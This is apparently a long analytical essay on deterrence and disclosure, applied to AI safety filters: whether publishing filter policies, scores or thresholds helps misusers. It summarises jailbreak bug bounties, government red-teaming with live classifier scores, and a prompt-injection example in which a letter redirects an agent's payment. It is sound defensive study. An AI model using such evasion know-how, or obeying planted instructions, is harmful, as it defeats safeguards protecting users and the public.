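In the English town of Burnley, crime began to fall a month before the first security camera went up, and the last three-quarters of the cameras brought little further reduction. At commuter car parks in Vancouver, crime fell after a bicycle patrol was announced but before the patrol started, and didn't rise immediately after it ended.

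The 22 cases are weaker evidence than they look. Crime fluctuates by chance, so it will dip just before many projects start. Authorities also tend to act when crime is unusually high, and it would often have fallen anyway. Smith and colleagues list ten possible causes of the early falls, including this one and projects that quietly started early. Only seven of the 22 studies gave a reason for the early fall or enough information to suggest one.

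The effect of publicity is easier to separate from that of enforcement in Stockton, in north-east England, because police there used decoy cars to catch thieves well before they told the public. Vehicle crime fell more sharply once the publicity began. But the earlier arrests may have made the publicity believable, and Smith and colleagues suggest that publicity may work only when there is enough real activity to support it. They also distinguish news of specific police action in a particular place from general crime prevention campaigns, which have usually had little effect.

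Publicity can restore a crime-prevention measure's effect when it starts to fade. The criminologist Gloria Laycock evaluated a scheme in which residents marked their property so police could identify it if it was stolen. Burglary fell in the first year, then began to rise again. In June of the second year, newspapers and television reported the first year's success, and burglary dropped almost to zero for the rest of the year.

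The largest body of evidence comes from a British government programme against burglary. In *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) compared burglary in 42 project areas with burglary in the rest of each police force's territory. In the three months before the projects officially started, burglary in the project areas fell significantly, by about as much as it did once they were running. Counting this early fall made the estimated number of burglaries prevented more than 50% higher for the 21 projects in northern England.

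Bowers and Johnson could rule out some other explanations for the fall in burglary. Burglary in the project areas had been fairly stable relative to the surrounding territory for nearly two years, so the fall wasn't simply a return from a peak. For the northern projects, they also had records of when workers fitted the locks, which makes a secret early start unlikely.

Among those 21 projects, the ones with formal publicity tended to prevent more burglaries. Burglary also tended to fall when a project increased its publicity, but the amount spent per household made no significant difference. This wasn't an experiment, so the pattern may arise because well-run projects both publicise more and prevent more burglaries. The field researchers rated projects with separate publicity campaigns as better run in nearly every respect.

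The form of the publicity may also matter. In a comparison of two projects, burglary fell after letters to householders, community meetings and visits from a crime prevention caravan, but not after posters and newspaper articles. Two projects are too few to settle the question, but a message delivered directly would plausibly have more effect than one on a poster.

Bowers and Johnson advise projects to publicise their work without naming the areas or times it covers, so that burglars overestimate the risk. They cite a study in which the authorities put up speed-camera signs but no cameras. About half the drivers surveyed said they had slowed down because they thought they were more likely to be caught. Drivers may exaggerate their own good behaviour, but their explanation fits the theory.

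Smith and colleagues go further and consider deception. They imagine a campaign that names three commonly stolen car models and claims that police are using them as decoys. A thief who picked one of these cars would have to wonder whether it was a trap, even if the police had hardly any decoys. Smith and colleagues argue that such lies would be justified, though they accept that this is debatable. Clarke and Eck likewise advise police that, to create early benefits on purpose, they need to understand how offenders see the situation and find ways to deceive them about it.

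Announcing more enforcement than exists deters offenders only until they discover the truth. Two large experiments, in India and Chile, show how quickly people can learn where actual enforcement is weak.

### Drivers and fish vendors who learned

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The experiment covered 183 police stations, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some stations held every checkpoint at the single best location, while others rotated them among three locations. The police ran checkpoints from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months, according to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*.

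Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either, although they stood on the road where police expected the most drunk drivers.

Banerjee and colleagues explain the difference with a learning model called a multi-armed bandit, in which drivers learn where the police are by driving, much as a gambler learns the odds of different slot machines by playing them. Drivers soon discover a fixed checkpoint and take another road, so it has the same effect as one of Lazear's published patrols even if nobody publishes its location. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017) reports that the best policy would put half the checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with, since drivers move to those roads when police watch the main one.

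The fish vendors in Chile learned even more. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and badly overfished species, each September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service in 2015 to test ways of enforcing the ban. Inspectors could confiscate illegal fish and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

The vendors travel in groups, called circuits, that set up in different street markets on different days of the week. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 circuits for inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of them on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. The same 83 circuits also differed in how often they were inspected, with 34 receiving frequent visits and 49 receiving about one a week. The researchers then sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

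Inspections reduced illegal sales, but predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Many vendors also learned to cheat during visits by no longer displaying hake and selling it from out of sight, such as from a cooler at the back of the stall. Frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones, apparently because vendors learned from each inspection how inspectors searched.

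Lazear's numbers help explain this. Suppose a vendor gains 10 from selling hake, faces a fine of 100, and expects a 20% chance of a visit. Selling openly would leave her 10 worse off on average, so she stops. Hiding the fish takes extra effort, which is as bad for her as losing 1. If hiding it avoids only a fifth of the fines, the expected fine is 16 and she still loses 7. But once she has learned to avoid 70% of the fines, with the number of patrols and the size of the fine unchanged, the expected fine falls to 6 and she gains 3 by selling in secret.

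Frequent inspections may fail only temporarily. In a simulation by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, frequent visits work better at first, then worse as vendors learn, then better again once both groups have learned about as much as they can. The real ban lasted only a month, so the experiment couldn't show whether this last reversal happens.

Neither experiment tested an announcement, since the police in Rajasthan didn't publish a timetable and the Chilean inspectors didn't explain which coolers they tended to overlook. The results are still relevant to disclosure because they show what people do with such information once they have it. They also show that when offenders can observe enforcement for themselves, silence delays their learning but doesn't prevent it.

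The Chilean researchers also tested a campaign asking people to respect the ban. The fisheries service sent letters to about 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) estimated that this campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective inspection scheme. It aimed to reduce what vendors could earn from illegal fish, so it could work without changing their risk of a fine, and it revealed nothing about inspections, such as a schedule vendors could learn. The government later expanded the campaign.

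### A warning at the moment of the attempt

Leaflets and posters reach many people who have no intention of committing a crime. Online, a company can warn someone just as they try to do something illegal. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced such warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to obtain sexual material involving children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes them as "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help".

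Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the person to specialist support. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but the support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

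OpenAI drew on advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from two academics, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan, who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. Newsroom America doesn't report the trial's results, and OpenAI's own warnings are only a few weeks old. For now, the case for the warnings is based on their design, which fits the evidence on publicity fairly well.

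The warning tells the person that OpenAI has detected the attempt and what will happen next, without needing to explain which words triggered it. The 24-hour pause makes the threat credible by imposing a small, immediate penalty. It also slows down learning. Someone who could otherwise make a hundred attempts in an evening can make only one detected attempt a day on the same account, which leaves fewer chances to find out what the filter misses. In Chile, by contrast, each extra visit by inspectors gave vendors another chance to learn how enforcement worked.

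Directing people to help works more like the Chilean posters, since it tries to reduce the desire to offend instead of raising the risk of offending. But a threat of punishment can undermine an offer of help, because people may avoid a support service if they fear that contacting it will expose them to the police. A warning that includes both has to make clear that the help is separate from the punishment.

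The pause applies to an account, so someone with a second account can carry on. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation on their platforms. This could make it harder to escape the consequences by moving to another participating service.

### When every request is checked

Most misuse of AI systems doesn't involve child abuse, and a blocked request usually has milder consequences. Lazear's road example needs some changes before it applies to AI safety filters.

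AI companies can run their classifiers on every request, so nobody gains by waiting for a time when they are off. The gaps are the harmful requests that the classifiers fail to recognise. Publishing which harmful requests they catch and which they miss would be the equivalent of publishing which miles are patrolled.

Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of being caught, even when a filter checks everything. Often the only penalty is a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, so the person has little reason not to try again. The filter may still prevent harm by withholding the answer.

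A misuser who keeps trying may eventually get past a filter. If the filter blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks a request today will probably block the same request tomorrow. Repetition alone may therefore achieve very little, but someone who learns from each refusal, like the vendors in Chile, could do better than these figures suggest.

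Account bans and police reports make an attempt at misuse less valuable on average because they penalize failure. Suppose success is worth 10 to the misuser. With a 5% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.5 on average before any penalty. The penalties below apply only to the 95% of attempts that the filter blocks.

| What may follow a blocked attempt | Expected penalty per attempt | Expected net gain per attempt |
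|---|---|---|
| A refusal and nothing else | 0 | +0.50 |
| A 10% chance of losing an account that costs 1 to replace | 0.095 | +0.405 |
| A 10% chance of losing an account that costs 20 to replace | 1.90 | −1.40 |
| A 1% chance of a police report that costs the misuser 100 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

These hypothetical numbers illustrate why a ban may deter one customer and not another. Someone with a free account and a spare email address loses almost nothing, while a business that had to verify its identity or a researcher with special access has much more to lose. Even rare police reports can deter people who live where the police will act on them. A criminal group operating from a country that tolerates it may reasonably ignore the risk of a police report (the last row).

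Companies can't heavily penalize every blocked request, because they would punish too many innocent people. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, a filter with a threshold of 50 blocked 79 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones. If each came from a different account and the company closed 10% of those accounts at random, it would ban about 50 honest users and 8 misusers. The company therefore needs to have a person review the case or see repeated violations before it penalizes an account. Innocent explanations are much rarer for images of child abuse, yet Newsroom America reports that at invideo AI, one of the companies that tested OpenAI's new image classifier, only one in four cases it flagged led to a ban.

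Bluffing is also harder with AI filters, because anyone can test a filter by sending it a request, whereas a car thief can't safely test whether a car is a decoy. If a company claimed to block a subject that it didn't, users would find out within minutes.

Review after the fact is different because users can't see it. They don't know how many conversations Anthropic's reviewers read, or how often its self-assessment check flags one. Announcing these checks could therefore deter many people the checks would never catch, much as the dummy cameras did on the buses. A company would still have good reason not to exaggerate its checks, because doing so would also mislead honest customers, who rely on what it tells them about who reads their conversations.

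### What an announcement should contain

An announcement deters misuse if it raises the penalty that people expect, and it helps them avoid enforcement if it raises their chance of success. The last row of the table shows how large the second effect can be if a disclosure reveals a gap that raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%. An attempt is then worth 2 before penalties, while the expected penalty from a police report falls to 0.8. The misuser can expect to gain 1.2 per attempt, so the threat no longer deters him. To restore deterrence, the company would have to report more than 2.5% of blocked attempts instead of 1%.

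Companies therefore deter misuse by saying that they detect it and what they do in response, such as reviewing conversations, closing accounts and contacting the police. Saying this reveals very little that would help someone succeed at misuse. People can avoid detection more easily if a company discloses where and when it doesn't happen, such as a subject that no classifier covers or a kind of customer whose conversations nobody reviews. Anthropic's July 2026 list of cybersecurity requests contains some of both kinds of information, since it also names subjects that its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover.

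Publishing how often misuse has consequences deters people only if the true rate is higher than they had assumed, and may reassure them if it is lower. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. If those referrals came from 20,000 blocked attempts at serious misuse, the rate would be the 1% in the table. If they came from 2 million, it would be one in 10,000, and the expected penalty would fall to about 0.01 per attempt. Someone who had assumed that the police hear about every attempt would find the second rate reassuring.

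Lazear's case of the 5 patrols is an exception to the advice to keep gaps secret, and it applies to human reviewers. A classifier can check every request, but a company can't employ enough people to read every conversation. If it spreads its reviewers across all kinds of misuse, the risk of getting caught may be too low to deter anyone. It might do better to announce that a person reads every flagged request about biological weapons. Misusers could infer that other subjects get less attention, but the company would lose little deterrence if it had too few reviewers on those subjects to deter anyone in the first place.

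## Is a filter safer when its workings are secret?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Computer security engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. They assume that attackers know how a system works, so they keep secret only a key that is easy to replace.

The principle applies only in part to AI safety filters. If it applied fully, companies could publish exactly how their filters work without weakening them. Someone who knows how a filter scores requests can get past it more easily, but persistent attackers can learn a lot about it without being told, and secrecy also has disadvantages for honest users.

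### A filter has no key

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a long random number, can read it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all, and knowing how a good cipher works doesn't reduce the number of keys to try. If one user's key leaks, she makes a new one, and everyone else's messages stay safe.

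A classifier has no equivalent of a secret key. Its owner wants to hide the boundary between the requests it blocks and those it allows, and that boundary follows from the classifier's design, weights and threshold. Anyone who has all three can work out on their own computer whether a request would get through. Keeping only the threshold secret gives little protection. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, someone who knew everything else could find the threshold with about seven requests, because each result can rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

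A company can't replace the boundary between what its filter blocks and allows as easily as a user can replace a cryptographic key. Retraining the filter takes longer, and most of the boundary has to stay where it is because the filter must still block requests for ransomware.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, identify a related problem for which they find no good analogue in computer security. Developers optimise many AI systems for a metric that stands in for what they want, and people who know the metric can game it. Releasing the full details can therefore make the system itself less useful.

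They still favour openness in general. They accept that hiding the design of a strong system can make it harder to attack, but object to secrecy as the main protection because it gives owners false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding faults. In their case study, AOL and Netflix published supposedly anonymous user data, and researchers then showed how to identify people in it. Organisations took the risk seriously only after such demonstrations.

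A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, makes the more modest argument that secrecy gives attackers more work to do. Its writer had helped to spread the slogan "no security through obscurity". How much work secrecy adds, and for how long, depends on what attackers can find out for themselves.

### Swire's model

In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire published a model of when disclosure helps security. He started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other: the programmers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War warning "loose lips sink ships." Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* explains that Swire separated two effects of disclosure. It may help attackers by alerting them to a weakness they would have missed, and it may help defenders by showing them what to fix.

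The combinations give four cases. Swire wrote long before AI filters existed, so the examples below are only illustrations.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the fact that chatbots have filters | Open source: a list of what a filter should block |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: a live classifier score shown to every user | Information sharing: a weakness that several companies need to repair |

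In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the model, Swire (2001) used the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain what makes secrecy effective. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less likely to catch someone who has walked the path before, seen a companion fall in or read about the pit online. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere.

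Most attacks on computers take little effort and are repeated. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) identifies the main differences between computers and most physical defences: the number of attacks, what attackers learn from each one, and how well they communicate. In 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its systems a month. Swire's sons, who played video games, could look up how other players had got past an obstacle almost as soon as a game came out.

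A filter on a public chatbot gets a mixed score on these conditions:

| Condition | When secrecy works best | An AI filter | Does this favour secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | The defence surprises someone who has never met it | A newcomer doesn't know what will trigger the filter | Yes |
| Number of attempts | Attackers get one try | Another request costs almost nothing, unless the company suspends the account | No |
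| Learning | A failed attack teaches nothing | A refusal reveals that a request failed, but not necessarily why | Partly |
| Communication | Attackers can't warn one another | Anyone can copy a prompt that worked | No |
| Change | The defender can rearrange the defence between attacks | The company can replace a classifier for every user at once, but has to retrain it first | Partly |

Secrecy is much more effective against casual misusers, who give up after one or two tries, than against people who keep trying or know someone who has succeeded.

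Anthropic makes a similar judgement in its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of the scale's four factors is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score for this factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A jailbreak's severity score can therefore rise when someone publishes it, even if the model and the filter haven't changed.

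Swire made an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who sees a companion fall into the pit learns where it is, but he can walk past a hidden camera repeatedly without noticing it. A filter that refuses a request is like the pit, and a review of conversations after the fact is like the camera, so the workings of the review should stay secret longer. But Swire pointed out that trespassers can work out where the camera is if the owner publishes its pictures. Anthropic's public reports on the operations it has disrupted carry some of this risk, since each reveals something its reviewers could notice.

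### How much does a refusal teach?

Learning is the hardest of Swire's conditions to assess. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) argued that defenders who underestimate how quickly attackers learn make bad decisions, because they assume attackers will need weeks to work something out. In a comment on the post, Swire agreed that learning is often hard to estimate.

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. A filter checks each action before the agent takes it, and an attacker can read the message the filter returns when it blocks one. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a letter from her landlord and adjust her rent payment. The letter raises the rent by €100, but somebody has also planted an instruction in it to pay a different account. The filter blocks the payment.

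If the filter blocks the rent payment without giving a reason, the agent abandons the task and the user's rent stays at the old amount. If it explains which check the payment failed, the attacker learns what evidence to fake. Man and colleagues prefer a message that only restates what the user authorised, in this case a change to the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment without the attacker learning how to pass the check.

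Man and colleagues found that how much a filter's explanations helped attackers depended on how carefully the explanations were designed. With a silent filter, 30.3% of attacks succeeded. When the filter sent messages that followed hand-written rules, 39.3% did. The researchers then trained a filter against an attacker that read every message. With this filter, 31.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks.

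Nearly a third of attacks succeeded even when the filter explained nothing. The quality of the filter's decisions mattered more than whether it explained them. In the main tests, the trained filter reduced the attack success rate from 78.4% with no filter to 14.1%. These attackers were trying to hijack somebody else's agent, so the exact figures may not apply to a person who asks a chatbot for something dangerous.

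### Guessing at the threshold

Honest people adapt to classifiers too. *Strategic Classification* (Moritz Hardt and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the owner publishes a rule and people then change the traits it measures if the result is worth the effort. A sensible owner anticipates this when choosing the rule.

Suppose a company gives some applicants special access to a model and scores their applications from 0 to 100. Applicants are qualified if their unpolished application scores at least 60. Polishing an application raises its score without making the applicant more qualified, and each added point takes 1 unit of effort. Access is worth 10 units of effort to each applicant. Four people apply, and only one, whose unpolished score is 55, is unqualified.

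| Threshold | Starts at 55 | Starts at 62 | Starts at 68 | Starts at 80 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, published | Polishes to 60, accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | 1 |
| 70, published | Gives up, rejected | Polishes to 70, accepted | Polishes to 70, accepted | Accepted | 0 |
| 70, secret, and everyone guesses 60 | Polishes to 60, rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | 2 |

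With a published threshold of 60, the unqualified applicant spends 5 to gain 10. Raising the threshold to 70 keeps him out, because he would have to spend 15 to gain the same 10. It also makes one qualified applicant spend 8 on polish and another spend 2.

When the company hides the threshold of 70, those two don't know they need to do anything, and the company rejects them. They lose access they deserved, and the company loses two good researchers. Apart from some wasted effort, the unqualified applicant is no worse off than under the published 70. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues use the term "price of opacity" for the extra errors a classifier makes when people have to guess its rule. They give conditions under which this price is positive, so the owner does better by publishing the rule.

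Secrecy can also work well. If the true threshold is 60 and everyone guesses 70, the company makes no mistakes, for much the same reason that dummy cameras protected the buses. The result depends on who guesses well. Secrecy may confuse a nurse who triggers an AI filter once a year more than an attacker who has sent it hundreds of requests and probably has a better idea of its boundary.

The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that owners often overstate the danger of gaming. People can game a rule only if they can change what it measures without changing what the owner cares about. Someone who pays her bills on time to improve her credit score isn't gaming it, because she really is paying on time. Owners have other reasons to prefer secrecy. Swire expected government agencies and companies with monopoly power to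 hide more about their security than is good for society.

This argument is weaker for AI filters than for credit scores, because someone trying to misuse an AI can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. But it helps explain why some filters depend on secrecy more than others. People can reword a request without changing what they want, so a filter that reads only requests is relatively easy to game. A filter that also reads the answer measures something closer to the harm, because the dangerous information has to appear there in some form.

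Disguising information to get it past a filter usually makes the model's answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of getting past Anthropic's older filters on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. Because the two results differed so much, the researchers worried that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

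### What Anthropic told its testers

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers record both what people knew about a filter and how often they beat it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version and a two-month test of a prototype, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

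Anthropic then improved the classifiers and tested the new version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

When Anthropic published the method in February 2025, it invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Nearly 14,000 people sent more than 800,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes may partly reflect greater effort.

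In Swire's terms, the test made learning easier than it would be for a real misuser and kept the defender from changing its defenses. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a real misuser would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix any weakness they found.

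Cunningham and colleagues report tests of three newer designs and of the 2025 approach. Testers again had eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk weakness if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 approach = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Testers' requests | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
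|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 approach: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, with the larger one checking only suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues published this formula, but not the classifiers' parameters or the score at which the system blocks an exchange.

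The final version clearly uses much less compute, but the evidence that it is safer is limited. If it were only as safe as the 2025 approach, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average in 198,000 requests, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two designs by raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing half of the questions, and giving testers the old questions with the rubrics it had used to grade the answers.

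No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for either of these designs, but outside experts found some for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic had published the general method nearly a year before the final results, and the measured rate of weaknesses fell over that time. This suggests that a company can publish a design in outline and still improve its filter, though nobody ran the same tests on a design that Anthropic had kept secret.

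Anthropic gave government testers far more information. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them prototypes before release, models with none, some, or all of the safeguards, details of the filters' architecture and known weaknesses, and the specific requests the filters should block. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

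Anthropic found that the documents helped the testers choose promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", and that the scores helped them refine their attacks. Scores give more information than refusals because a tester who sees that two blocked requests scored 92 and 71 can tell which came closer to getting through, while an ordinary user sees only two refusals.

The testers found several serious weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw. Anthropic doesn't say how much time the extra information saved, and the testers were expert teams that worked with it for months. But its account is strong evidence against publishing live scores, because the information that helped friendly experts find weaknesses would also help hostile ones, who wouldn't report what they found.

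### Filters that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their safety classifiers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta with Llama Guard. In Kerckhoffs's terms, these classifiers are already in the enemy's hands, because attackers can run them and see every score they give.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested Llama Guard and several other filters against ten known types of jailbreak, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on similar topics. Nearly every type of jailbreak could be detected by at least one filter. Earlier studies often tested jailbreaks on models without filters, so they probably exaggerated how well these attacks work in practice.

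That is good news for anyone who runs an open classifier, with two qualifications. The jailbreaks that Xin and colleagues used mostly came from research on beating models, not filters, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who has downloaded a filter and studied it. And to get the benefit of "at least one filter", a developer would have to run them all. If six filters each independently blocked a random 5% of harmless requests, together they would block about 26%.

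Llama Guard did much worse in the tests by Man and colleagues, where the attacker adapted to each response. It lowered the success rate of attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 66.3% to 65.1%. Secrecy wouldn't have helped, because the attacker already couldn't see inside the filter. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, but a payment to the wrong account can be recognized as harmful only by comparing it with the user's request.

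The main argument for open classifiers is that they protect products that would otherwise have no filter. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when no central authority can install the defence for everyone. Small companies that build on open-weight models fit this description well. A large company that runs one model on its own servers is closer to Swire's military case, because it can repair its filter without telling anyone how it works.

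Open classifiers also share a weakness with mass-market software. An attacker who finds a way past one copy may have found a way past all of them, and the developer can't force people to update copies they have downloaded. Each company gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy, which works a little like a key because the company can keep it private and replace it. But it is a weak key, since most companies prohibit similar things and replacing the policy doesn't remove any general blind spots in the classifier.

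### A published policy and a hidden boundary

A company can explain which requests its filter is meant to block without revealing how the filter recognises them. Anthropic did this in its July 2026 list of cybersecurity requests, which names dozens of activities and explains why it classified them as it did. It prohibits activities that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It classes reverse engineering malware (taking malicious software apart to see how it works) as benign because defenders need to do it. For vulnerability finding, it aims to block only what other widely available models can't easily do, so what it blocks should change as those models improve.

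The list gives no scores, thresholds or examples of wording that would pass, so apart from the gaps it names, it helps an attacker very little. But a malware analyst can use it to tell that a blocked request was probably a false positive.

The list is also approximate by design, because the safety margin covers many requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow. The margin is useful partly because attackers can probe for requests that the filter only just permits. The company needs those requests to be harmless, so it moves the boundary further from the dangerous ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models.

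The earlier example of 10,000 requests can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose attackers learn to lower the danger score of any harmful request by 30 points, while honest users behave as before.

| What attackers can do | The filter acts above a score of | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't lower their scores | 50 | 79 | 495 |
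| They can lower their scores by 30 | 50 | 60 | 495 |
| They can lower their scores by 30, and the company widens the margin | 20 | 79 | 1,980 |

The company has to block 1,485 more harmless requests to catch as many harmful ones as before. Honest users therefore benefit when the company keeps scores and thresholds secret, because anything that helps attackers lower their scores causes either more misuse or more mistaken blocks. They benefit much less from secrecy about what the filter is supposed to block.

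Even a perfect description of the policy won't help an honest user get high-risk work, such as the security tester's exploit, past the filter, because the filter can't tell who is asking. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. Verifying users' identities would let Anthropic narrow the margin for trusted users without telling anyone else where the boundary is.

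## How do people who get past filters learn to do it?

People who get past filters can learn from what companies publish, by probing the filter, or by copying each other. Fears about disclosure concern the first of these, but studies of jailbreakers mostly describe the other two. The studies rarely mention official documents, although none of the researchers set out to measure how much such documents help.

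### Who tries, and why?

Most people who try to get past a filter aren't criminals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of British adults in summer 2024. The researchers screened 3,270 people, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. Many people wouldn't call what they do jailbreaking, so the researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task and, if so, whether they had tried to get the answer anyway.

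Of the 834 people who answered, 351 had met a refusal and 231 had tried to get past one. Those 231 are 28% of everyone who answered and about two-thirds of those who had met a refusal. If the sample is representative, roughly one British adult in eleven had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024.

Jailbreakers were about equally likely to say they did it to explore the chatbot's limits (129 people), for entertainment (121) or to get specific information (120), and about a hundred people gave more than one reason. Men made up about three-quarters of the jailbreakers but 57% of the sample. People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots highly were more likely to have tried jailbreaking, as were the newest and the longest-standing users. But when Grosse and Ebert put these traits into a single statistical model, none reliably predicted who would jailbreak.

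The researchers didn't ask whether the attempts worked or where people got the idea. Anyone who wanted help with a crime also had good reason not to say so.

The survey mostly covers two kinds of people, the curious and frustrated honest users. The curious want to see what the chatbot will do, and often don't care about the answer. Frustrated honest users want the answer and think the refusal was a mistake. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Researchers and criminals are much rarer, so a general survey will include very few of them. Researchers look for weaknesses so that someone can fix them, and criminals want the help that the filter is meant to withhold.

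When a filter blocks an honest user's request by mistake, she may get frustrated and learn to evade the filter. If she posts what worked, a criminal can use it too. A clear policy page would be most useful to users like her. If she could see that the company meant to allow her request, she might report the mistake instead of working around it.

### Learning by trying

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They included professors, engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers found them through the online discussions where they posted their results, so the sample consists of people who shared openly. None of them admitted to wanting to do harm.

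Most of the people in *Summon a demon and bind it* got past filters in their own time. They mention curiosity and fun most often, but some were worried about what the technology might do. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive had less control over his models than he thought. Others did it for work, hoped to be hired to do it, or enjoyed the attention.

People who get past filters learned largely by experimenting. One described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Several talked about magic or alchemy because they couldn't explain why one prompt worked and another failed. They also borrowed heavily from each other and were careful to give credit. A few people's collections became public references that the companies making the models also used.

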